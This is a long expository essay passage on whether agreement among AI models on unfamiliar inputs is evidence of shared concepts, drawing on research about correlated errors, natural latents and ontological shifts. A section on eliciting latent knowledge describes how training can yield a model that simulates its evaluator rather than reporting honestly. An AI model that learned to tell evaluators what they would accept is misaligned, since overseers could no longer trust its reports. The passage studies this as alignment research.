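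Extending a line to more extreme inputs is also risky, because agreement can stop falling if networks revert to a constant answer far from their training data. The developers of the road models could fit a line for Norway from unlabelled winter photographs, but they can't fit one for streets buried in volcanic ash because they have no photographs of them.

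## Models that agree on unfamiliar inputs for the wrong reasons

Premise 3 is that models also agree on inputs unlike anything in training, but sometimes they do so for reasons that have little to do with the concept people hope will carry over. Suppose two road models label a photograph of a street buried in volcanic ash, and both report no pedestrian. Both may still be able to tell a person from other shapes under the ash. It may also be that neither gets anything useful from the image, and both give the answer that was most common in training. Or both may have learned the same false rule, for example that pedestrians always differ in colour from the road.

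Agreement on one photograph doesn't distinguish these explanations, since a default or a false rule will sometimes be right by luck, but more photographs help. Models with a shared understanding change their answer when a grey, ash-covered person is in the street. Models that rely on a default give the same answer to nearly every picture of ash. Models with the false rule miss the grey person but may report a bright red fire hydrant as a pedestrian.

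### Drift towards a constant answer

Neural networks often have a predictable default. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions tend to approach the best constant guess. This is the answer that would have had the lowest average penalty in training if the network had ignored its inputs:

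f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ ℓ(f, yᵢ)

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels, and ℓ is the penalty for answering f when the label is yᵢ. For an ordinary classifier, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training data. If 80% of the Californian photographs contain no pedestrian, that guess is 80% "no pedestrian" and 20% "pedestrian". For a model that predicts a quantity and is trained with a squared-error penalty, the best constant guess is the average of the training labels.

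Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets, using three kinds of loss function, and tested them on shifted inputs such as sketches, blurred faces and product reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the models' predictions tended to be to the best constant guess.

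In their explanation, each layer computes σ(Wφ + b), where φ is the incoming activation, W the layer's weights, b its biases (numbers that do not depend on the input) and σ a simple nonlinear function. Training adapts W to the few directions in which familiar inputs vary. The activations of an unfamiliar input lie largely outside those directions, so Wφ is small. Later layers shrink the signal further, until the output depends mostly on the biases. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced nearly the best constant guess. Models that also predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values on unfamiliar inputs, which shows that outputs do not simply shrink to zero.

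The best constant guess depends on the labels and the penalty, but not on the architecture, so two differently built models trained on the same labels should drift towards the same output. This is an inference from the results of Kang and colleagues, who measured each model's distance from the constant, not agreement between models. In the road example, both models would answer "no pedestrian" to every photograph of ash, so they would agree on all of them. If a fifth of the photographs contained a pedestrian, both models would miss every one, and their error consistency would be 1, the maximum.

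Whether the models would name the same label depends on how common each label was in training. With ten equally common labels, the constant guess gives each a probability of 10%, so the input's slight remaining influence determines which label is most probable. Two models could therefore assign almost identical probabilities and still name different labels.

A default response can also be useful. In one experiment, a model earned 1 point for naming the right category out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. Always naming the same category would earn an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4, or −3.5 points, so the best fixed response is to abstain. Models trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar. If several such models all abstained on a picture of ash, abstaining would be sensible, but their agreement would not show that any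 of them understood the picture.

Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. When the researchers altered handwritten digits with optimised noise, the signal inside the network grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and gave them to a model that predicts age. It predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If several models had learned that cue, they would agree that a grainy photograph shows an old person, but because of a shared error rather than a default to the constant. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet characterise when the drift occurs.

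Their networks were small, and none of them generated text. Language models can also give placeholder answers, though probably through a different mechanism. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (September 2026) repeatedly asked a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model for its answer before it had finished a mathematics problem. In 134 cases the answers agreed and were wrong. Two annotators judged that the model had settled on a wrong value in only 25% of these cases and had not converged on any answer in 57%. The rest were artefacts of the answer format.

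### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins represent familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Some of the models take the positions of atoms in space as input, while others take protein sequences, protein structures or molecules written as text. The set also included general language models. The researchers sampled structures from five datasets and took each model's representation of them from its last hidden layer.

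They used four measures:

- Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA) is a local version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models.
- Distance correlation is a global measure of whether inputs that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.
- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many variables are needed to describe one model's representations.
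- Information imbalance measures how well one model's nearest neighbours predict closeness in another model.

To calculate information imbalance, take each input's nearest neighbour in model A and find its rank among the input's neighbours in model B. For N inputs,

Δ(A→B) ≈ (2/N) × average rank in B

With 50,000 inputs, unrelated models would have an average rank of about 25,000 and an imbalance of 1. An average rank of 250 would give an imbalance of 0.01. If the imbalance is near zero in both directions, the two models contain almost the same information about which inputs are alike.

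On small molecules, models that read text strings and models that read atomic positions were more similar than any pair of vision and language models in the study by Huh and colleagues. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures were almost twice as similar as the small-molecule pairs. Intrinsic dimension ranged from about 5 to 10 across datasets but differed little between models on the same dataset.

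The familiar inputs were inorganic materials from OMat24, and most of the models that read atomic positions had been trained on data from that collection. Models that predicted the materials' energies more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Weak models resembled neither the strong models nor one another. Training data affected similarity more than architecture did. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were more like EquiformerV2 models trained on it than like eSEN models trained on another collection.

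The unfamiliar inputs were molecules from OMol25, many of them large and complex. Almost all the models performed poorly on them, yet their representations contained nearly the same information.

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Energy predictions | More accurate | Mostly poor |
| Local similarity (CKNNA) | Higher | Lower |
| Global similarity (distance correlation) | Lower | Higher |
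| Information imbalance | Often high, especially between weak models | Near zero for most pairs |
| Models cluster by | Training data | Architecture |

Whether the models agree more or less on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the measure. They may share a coarse arrangement of the molecules, perhaps by size or composition, while differing on which molecules are most alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* predicts that models will hardly align on inputs far from their training data. It supports this with evidence that language models and text-embedding models have less similar neighbourhoods for rarer words. The drop in local similarity on the molecules fits that prediction, but the rise in global similarity does not.

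Edamadaka and colleagues describe the representations of the molecules as low in information. The main evidence for this is the models' poor energy predictions. Information imbalance cannot establish it on its own, because it shows only that two models contain the same information, not how much. The representations had an intrinsic dimension of about 10, as they did for the familiar materials, so they had not collapsed to a point. The models still organized the molecules, but apparently in a way that left out much of the chemistry.

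This resembles the shared default that Kang and colleagues found, but their networks drifted towards an answer fixed by the training labels, while these representations depended mostly on architecture. Comparing the models with untrained networks of the same designs would help show how much of the common arrangement exists before training. UMA, the best model on the familiar materials, had also trained on OMol25, so the molecules were not new to it. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the other models need more varied training data.

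### Shared errors in language models

Models can also respond to the content of an input and go wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

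More accurate models shared more of their errors. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when the models had the same developer. On the other leaderboard, a shared architecture or developer mattered more than accuracy.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the models were independent, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will also agree on the true answer and be marked wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that allows for each model's habits in choosing wrong options. GPT-4.1 and a small Claude model both failed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as the baseline predicted. But all four models in the comparison failed the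 same six of the 46 questions, and the key may be wrong on one of these, where it lists B and every model answered D.

Recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on judging which of two responses was better. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation among frontier models barely changed after adjusting for how difficult weaker models found each item. On a safety dataset, the three models were right only 71% of the time on average, and the correlation was 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting gave no benefit.

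*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) counted errors among unanimous votes by language models on medical questions. On three standard sets, the models voted unanimously on 55% to 59% of questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On an expert-level set, they still voted unanimously on 29% of questions, but 79% of those answers were wrong. The reliability of unanimous answers on the standard sets was therefore a poor guide to their reliability on the expert set. All of these are ordinary benchmark questions rather than inputs unlike anything in training, but the harder ones give some idea of what happens as models approach the limits of their knowledge.

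Models also share judgements that people do not. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models classified students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference at only 0.52 to 0.60. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared the sentences that models and human readers select from documents. After correction for chance, overlap rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026. The models' overlap with readers also grew, but only to the level of overlap among readers. The extra agreement between models shows that they can share preferences that do not come from a better grasp of what readers want, though it is not an error, because there is no correct selection.

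### Correlated forecasts

Forecasting seems a natural test of agreement on new cases, since a model trained before an event cannot have read about the outcome. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave to yes minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some answers may have been in the training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions most likely to have leaked. Spiro concludes that the three models work as "a single oracle with noise".

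The number is less striking than it looks, because every model's error on a question contains the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities independently of each other and of the outcome. Their errors still have the correlation

corr(e₁, e₂) = Var(o) / (Var(o) + Var(p))

If half the events happen, the variance of the outcomes, Var(o), is 0.25. If the forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.25, their variance, Var(p), is 0.0625, and the correlation between the errors is 0.80. Two forecasters who guessed at random would therefore have errors about as correlated as the three models' errors. Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not would remove this effect.

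Other results in the study are better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their Brier scores, which are average squared errors, were about twice as high as those of the forecasting site's human community. The models' biases across topics also resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared, with a correlation of 0.87. This would be consistent with the biases having a common origin in human writing, but the correlation is based on only five topics.

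### Separating accuracy from correlation

How often two models share an error depends on how often each is wrong and on how strongly their errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two. If models 1 and 2 accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

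p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each misjudge 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both models are wrong about 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. In tests of 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing two models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed the rate of shared errors. That rate went from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' activations and from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

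Contradictions can reveal some of these errors without an answer key. For example, 61 cannot be both below and above 72, so if two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both accept only the claim that 61 is above 72, their answers are consistent and wrong, and an observer who knew no arithmetic would not notice. Gorbett and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from unlabeled answers how often this happens without further assumptions. Likewise, agreement on a novel case cannot by itself show that two models have extended a concept correctly, because they would give the same answers even if the opposite extension were correct.

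Agreement can hide many errors. On three datasets, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models jointly accepted were false. The error rate that could be certified from contradictions was at most 11%. On a set of simple factual statements, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's activations whether the model represents a claim as true. Pairs of probes shared errors on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. A detector trained to find shared errors scored 0.82 on familiar datasets, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen.

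### One reading of an ambiguous task

A single model's repeated answers can also agree without being right. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three coding models programming tasks with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed whole numbers, decimals and text. The models consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number.

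The researchers sampled ten programs for each task. On the altered versions of one benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of tasks, and in 23% to 55% of tasks the programs followed a single wrong reading. Unclear descriptions increased inconsistency among the programs 2.79-fold on average, but on many tasks nothing in the model's output indicated that the description allowed another reading.

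"Wrong" here means different from what the test's author intended. Returning the largest number of any kind is a sensible reading, and many programmers might choose it. So the models may follow the same convention as most people and still misinterpret a particular user's request. A model can fail in the same way when it applies a concept to a novel case, if it extends the concept reasonably but not as the person who gave the instruction intended.

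An ambiguous prompt allows several readings of one request, while an underspecified training procedure could return several different models. Sampling one model ten times tests how consistently that model follows one reading, but not whether a model trained from another random seed would follow the same one. Ten samples can also miss less common readings. A reading that the model follows 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in them, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out readings as rare as 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 samples.

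### When agreement is still evidence

A defender of convergence can reply that shared errors weaken the evidence from agreement but do not remove it, especially if the models were trained independently and differ in data and design. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) offers some support. It tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions and found that larger majorities were associated with more reliable answers (a correlation of 0.88). Part of this correlation is automatic, because when the majority is right, a larger majority means more correct models. But the majority was right on 95 of the 106 questions where access to reference material increased agreement.

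How much agreement adds depends on accuracy as well as correlation. For two equally accurate models and a question with two possible answers, the formula from Gorbett and colleagues gives the chance that an agreed answer is right:

| Accuracy of each model | Agreed answer right, independent errors | Agreed answer right, error correlation 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 99% | 95% |
| 60% | 69% | 63% |
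| 40% | 31% | 37% |

At 92% accuracy, roughly that of the three frontier judges, agreement is useful even with correlated errors. At 60%, an agreed answer is only three percentage points more likely to be right than a single model's. At 40%, it is less likely to be right than a single model's, because the models are more likely to be wrong together than right together. A distribution shift can lower the models' accuracy while they continue to agree, and it may also change how correlated their errors are.

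Measuring how independent models are requires some questions with trusted answers. Researchers calculate the correlation ρ between the models' errors and convert it into an effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n models. They also need to allow for difficulty, because even independent models tend to fail the same hard questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. To allow for difficulty, Kohli grouped the questions by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, then simulated models that had the same error rates within each group but voted independently. The majority vote of the simulated models was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72% for the real models. The real models' effective number of votes was about 2.2, and when all nine agreed, they were right 91%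 of the time. Many of these questions divide people too, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

Correlations between pairs of models do not show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If the third is wrong when exactly one of the other two is wrong, and right otherwise, all three never fail at once. If the reverse holds, all three fail on a quarter of questions. The pairwise correlations are zero in both cases. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers failed together on 5.2% of mathematics problems, compared with 2.3% predicted from the pairs. The 5.2% is only 17 of 330 problems, and faulty answer keys would produce the same pattern.

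The fact that two models come from different developers is weak evidence that their errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Some pairs do appear to differ. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), deviations by Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. Hossain and colleagues also found that frontier judges and small open-weight judges had nearly independent errors, with a correlation of 0.07, but the open-weight judges were right only about two thirds of the time.

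When a novel case has no trusted answer, users can test an agreed answer by showing the models relevant evidence and seeing whether they change it. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that showing models counter-evidence retrieved for this purpose overturned 14% to 27% of wrong unanimous answers and only 3% to 6% of correct ones. Merely telling the models to argue the other side overturned none. Most wrong answers did not change even after the models saw the evidence, so an answer that passes this test may still be a shared error.

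Independence measured on familiar inputs may also disappear on unfamiliar ones. Edamadaka and colleagues found that training data largely determined which models were alike on familiar materials, while architecture did so on unfamiliar molecules. Two models with the same architecture but different training data might therefore be usefully different on the materials and nearly identical on the molecules.

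## Whether concepts carry over when the world model changes

Premise 4 is that models agree when the world model itself changes. A street buried in ash is a new kind of input, but a road model can still describe it with the categories it already has. An ontological crisis can happen without any new input, if the model starts to describe the familiar photographs of Californian motorways as flows of mass and momentum. Tests on shifted data do not cover this case, because they change the inputs but not the trained model.

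The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* distinguishes ontic shifts, which concern a particular thing, from ontological shifts, which concern a class of things. Learning that a dog called Fido exists is an ontic shift. Concluding that dogs don't exist, or that they are fundamentally different from what one had thought, is an ontological shift. Only an ontological shift can leave a goal about dogs without a clear meaning. To illustrate the danger, the essay describes a system with reliable safety properties that stops treating human beings as a real category.

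### One problem or two

Armstrong (2016), in *Ontological crisis = out of environment behaviour?*, suggested that ontological crises and bad behaviour in new environments "might in fact be the same problem in disguise". In both cases, an agent has learned to respond to regular features of its environment that are now missing, either because the new environment lacks them or because the agent has discovered that they were not what it took them for. If Armstrong is right, the results on shifted and unfamiliar inputs, many of which are discouraging, are also evidence about ontological crises.

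One reply to the post disagrees. An agent that keeps labelled examples can resolve a crisis by using them to define its concepts again in the new ontology. On this view, the regular features are still there, and the agent only has to compute them differently. But in a new environment, the old data may not contain the answer, and then only more data can help.

Suppose the developers of the road model keep 10,000 photographs with the pedestrians marked. After the model adopts its ontology of flows, they train it to find the patterns of flow that match the marks. This should work for ordinary Californian scenes, so the reply is right that a crisis need not destroy a concept. But several patterns might fit all 10,000 photographs and still classify a person half buried in ash differently. The new definition is then underspecified, just as a retrained classifier can be. A finer ontology can make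 this worse because it allows more distinctions that the old labels don't cover. Keeping the examples turns the crisis into an ordinary problem of extrapolation, which is close to Armstrong's view.

Another participant in the discussion proposed that an agent could learn any new ontology but keep assigning value in the old one. It would switch only after finding a translation that preserved its value judgments. This would prevent a sudden loss of the goal. However, the agent could check the translation only on cases it could evaluate using the old ontology, which excludes the difficult ones.

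### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the best theoretical case that concepts can survive a change of ontology. Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal structures. They think concepts largely converge in practice, among people and among neural networks, but they want to know when mathematics can guarantee it.

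Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The data X come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as measurements from two places. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible combination of X₁ and X₂, but they explain the data with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever latent variable Bob uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of Alice's, so her concept can be translated into his ontology.

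The answer depends on two conditions. Mediation means that the latent variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. For someone who knows its value, X₁ contains no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy means that each part of the data is enough to determine the latent variable by itself. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

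A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. Measuring any sizeable region of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one region provide almost no further information about a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's determines Alice's. If it did not, then for some value of Bob's variable, Alice's might be "high" with probability 0.9 and "low" with probability 0.1. By redundancy, Alice's value can be read from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so the two readings always match. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent for a given value of Bob's variable, so the readings are independent too. But independent readings would differ in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of cases. Avoiding this contradiction requires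 Alice's variable to have a single value for each value of Bob's.

### A coin of unknown bias

A coin's bias, its long-run share of heads, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X₁ is the coin's first 1,000 flips, and X₂ is the next 1,000. If Alice doesn't know the bias, 700 heads in X₁ give her good reason to expect about 700 in X₂. But X₁ adds nothing to her forecast of X₂ if she already knows that the bias is 0.7, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly.

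The bias satisfies redundancy only approximately. Each thousand-flip half gives an estimate of the bias with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so both halves will usually support "about 0.7" but not the same third decimal place. The size of the parts matters because a single flip gives very little information about the bias.

Suppose Bob has a physical theory of the coin. His latent variables are the position of its centre of mass and the motion of the thumb that flips it, and his theory has no term for bias. If these variables account for everything the two halves have in common, they must determine the coin's approximate bias. Alice can be sure of this without knowing any mechanics, because she can check both conditions in her own model before anyone has thought of Bob's theory. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest natural latents as a way for scientists to choose concepts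 that future theories will preserve.

No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob can use X₁, the complete record of the first half, as his latent variable, because once he conditions on it, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

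The guarantee also has an approximate form. Let H(Λ_A | Λ_B) be the average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains for someone who knows Bob's. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med measures how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation and ε_red how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the bound for a simple concept, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first thousand flips. The first half settles this exactly, and the second half leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. If Bob's variable is the bias, ε_med is 0 and the bound is about 0.12 bits. A yes-or-no question has that much uncertainty when one answer is about 98% probable. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. For a coin with a bias of 0.7, the majority is practically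 certain.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X, which is in doubt for novel cases. Suppose they agree about the 2,000 flips, and then someone switches on a magnet under the table. Alice expects another thousand flips to follow the old bias, but Bob knows that the coin contains iron and expects a different result. His variables still determine the bias during the first 2,000 flips. But "the bias" could now mean a property of the coin alone, which the magnet doesn't change, or the coin's tendency in its surroundings, which the magnet does change. We can't tell which of these Alice's concept was from flips made before the magnet was switched on.

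Wentworth and Lorell allow for such cases, since X need not include everything the agents observe. Their guarantee covers only the part of the world where the agents' predictions match, so the agents can disagree elsewhere. For example, Goodman's "green" and "grue" are perfect translations of each other for the emeralds observed so far.

*A visual guide to natural latents* describes a sample of flowers in which tulips are red and less than 1 metre tall, while sunflowers are yellow and generally taller than 1.5 metres. Species is a natural latent between height and colour because either one reveals the species, and within a species the two are unrelated. If Alice defines tulips as red flowers up to 1 metre tall, and Bob defines "snarks" as red flowers up to 1.2 metres tall, their categories match on the whole sample, but a red flower of 1.1 metres would be a snark and not a tulip. The guide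 also notes that species is a natural latent only relative to this sample, since someone could paint all the world's tulips blue.

A concept can also lose its role even when it can be translated. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", and chemists can restate many of his observations in terms of oxygen. But their theory has no place for phlogiston, so an agent whose goal was to conserve phlogiston would need a new goal. The theorem guarantees that Bob's variables contain the information in Alice's, but Bob might not represent that information as a separate concept, and his goals might never refer to it. Wentworth and Lorell add that two agents trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

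The theory also had a gap, which later work closed. The guarantee requires a strict natural latent, a variable that each part of the data determines. A looser version of the conditions allows random noise in the latent variable and is easier to test on real data. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that wherever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one exists too. The forum version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof, but a later update reported a fatal flaw in it. About a year afterwards, Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that the strict version's total error is at most 1,771 times the loose version's. Later proofs lowered the factor to 96. With that factor, a total loose error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the strict error is below about 1 bit, which is no guarantee for a yes-or-no concept. The smallest factor that works is at least about 1.95 and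 may be close to that.

The theorem deals with one latent variable over one division of the data, whereas a world model contains many concepts at different levels of generality. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the result to whole collections of latent variables. If two models organise the same data perfectly by the theory's measure, each concept in one model is a function of the matching concept in the other and the more general concepts above it. Like the theorem, this result requires both models to describe the same data.

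### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Agents with the same concepts can still pursue different goals. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study the problem of training a system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, developers train a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer that are all correct. The model could learn to report either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would say it is. Both rules score perfectly in training, but they give different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

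The paper formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if they have the same set of optimal policies for every distribution available for training. The two functions may still give different scores. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, on some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly under U.

The central lemma is about training strategies that may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, such a strategy may produce an agent that pursues Ũ on new distributions. This follows from the definitions, because the agents the strategy may produce include one that is optimal for U on the training distributions and for Ũ elsewhere.

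Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other data. The strategy may then produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, the strategy is certain to produce such a model. For example, if the engineer always overlooks one kind of error, an honest model loses marks for reporting it, so every fully capable agent learns to simulate the engineer.

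The lemma does not show how likely this failure is when the training feedback is perfect. It also applies only if the strategy is indifferent between all agents that behave optimally in training, and real training procedures usually favour some over others. The hundred copies of BERT, for example, all failed on passive sentences. Training could favour honest models or models that simulate the evaluator, and the lemma doesn't show which. The paper's abstract rules out certainty for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour, which is broader than the theorem because the theorem also requires indifference.

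Wentworth and Lorell let the agents' concepts differ but require their predictions to match, whereas Friedl and colleagues let the goals differ but assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables. This assumption deliberately excludes ontology mismatch, so the ambiguity arises even without an ontological crisis. A model that simulates the engineer may also have an accurate concept of correct code. Several such models could agree on every new piece of code and all be wrong about the same subtle flaws.

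One theorem the paper relies on gives more support to convergence. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that acts nearly optimally under every distribution shift must have learned nearly the true causal model. Two such agents would therefore have nearly the same causal model. But the theorem assumes success under every shift, so it gives no reason to infer success on new cases from agreement on familiar ones.

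### Moral views outside ordinary cases

Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) applies a similar idea to human values. The title refers to a statistical fact. Grip strength and arm strength, for example, are strongly correlated, but the person with the strongest grip usually doesn't have the strongest arm. The word "strength" is useful for comparing most people but becomes ambiguous near the top.

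Alexander thinks happiness works the same way. Scandinavian countries rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotions, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. A child might learn the word "happiness" from clear cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't settle whether happiness is satisfaction or positive emotion, so two children could learn different rules, agree on 99.9% of questions, and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

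Alexander also treats moral systems as classifiers that fit the same ordinary cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But if each group could remake the universe according to its own system, the results would have almost nothing in common. Alexander admits that the statistical comparison understates this divergence, because a person with an excellent grip still has a strong arm, while one moral system's ideal world may be an abomination to followers of another. He prefers to compare moral systems to lines on a railway map that share a stretch of track and then turn off in opposite directions.

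A small invented model shows how this could happen. Let two moral views score an outcome as a + b and a − b, where a is what they both care about and b is something one favours and the other opposes. If a and b vary independently, the correlation between the scores is

corr = (Var(a) − Var(b)) / (Var(a) + Var(b))

Suppose that in ordinary life b's standard deviation is a tenth of a's. The correlation between the two views' scores is then 0.98, and if the scores follow bell curves, the views agree on which of two outcomes is better about 94% of the time. If new technology makes b vary ten times as much as a, the correlation becomes −0.98 and agreement falls to about 6%, even though neither view has changed.

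*Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that the components of happiness conflict even in ordinary cases. It argues that the most meaningful life involves constant struggle, so more meaning brings less positive emotion. This argument rests on what such a life is like, which is weak evidence for a correlation across whole populations. If the objection is right, happiness is a poor example of a concept whose components diverge only at the extremes. The objection would not affect the argument about morality, where the agreement on ordinary cases is easier to see.

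A commenter's point about the essay connects it to natural latents. If satisfaction, positive emotion and meaning were three imperfect measurements of one underlying thing, researchers could extract what they share and call it happiness. But if they are different things that people care about, no statistical method can determine how much weight each deserves. The bias carries over in the coin example because both halves measure a single underlying thing.

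Alexander restricts the problem to people like himself who think morality depends on human conceptions of it. He says someone who believes in objective moral facts should "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But that person still has to find out what the facts are. If ordinary cases fit several moral systems equally well, agreement on those cases does not show which system is true.

### Which concepts are likely to carry over

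A natural latent must leave traces in many separate parts of the world and explain what those parts have in common. The table applies both conditions to several concepts from the examples.

| Concept | Two parts of the data | Can each part reveal it? | Does it explain what they share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin's bias | Two halves of the flips | Approximately | Yes |
| Coin's majority side | Two halves of the flips | Usually | No, since 510 and 900 heads lead to different forecasts |
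| Temperature of a gas | Two distant regions | Approximately | Approximately |
| Flower's species | Its height and its colour | Yes, in the sample | Yes, in the sample |
| Colour of a bicycle | Two small patches of a photograph of it | Mostly | No, since they also share the lighting |

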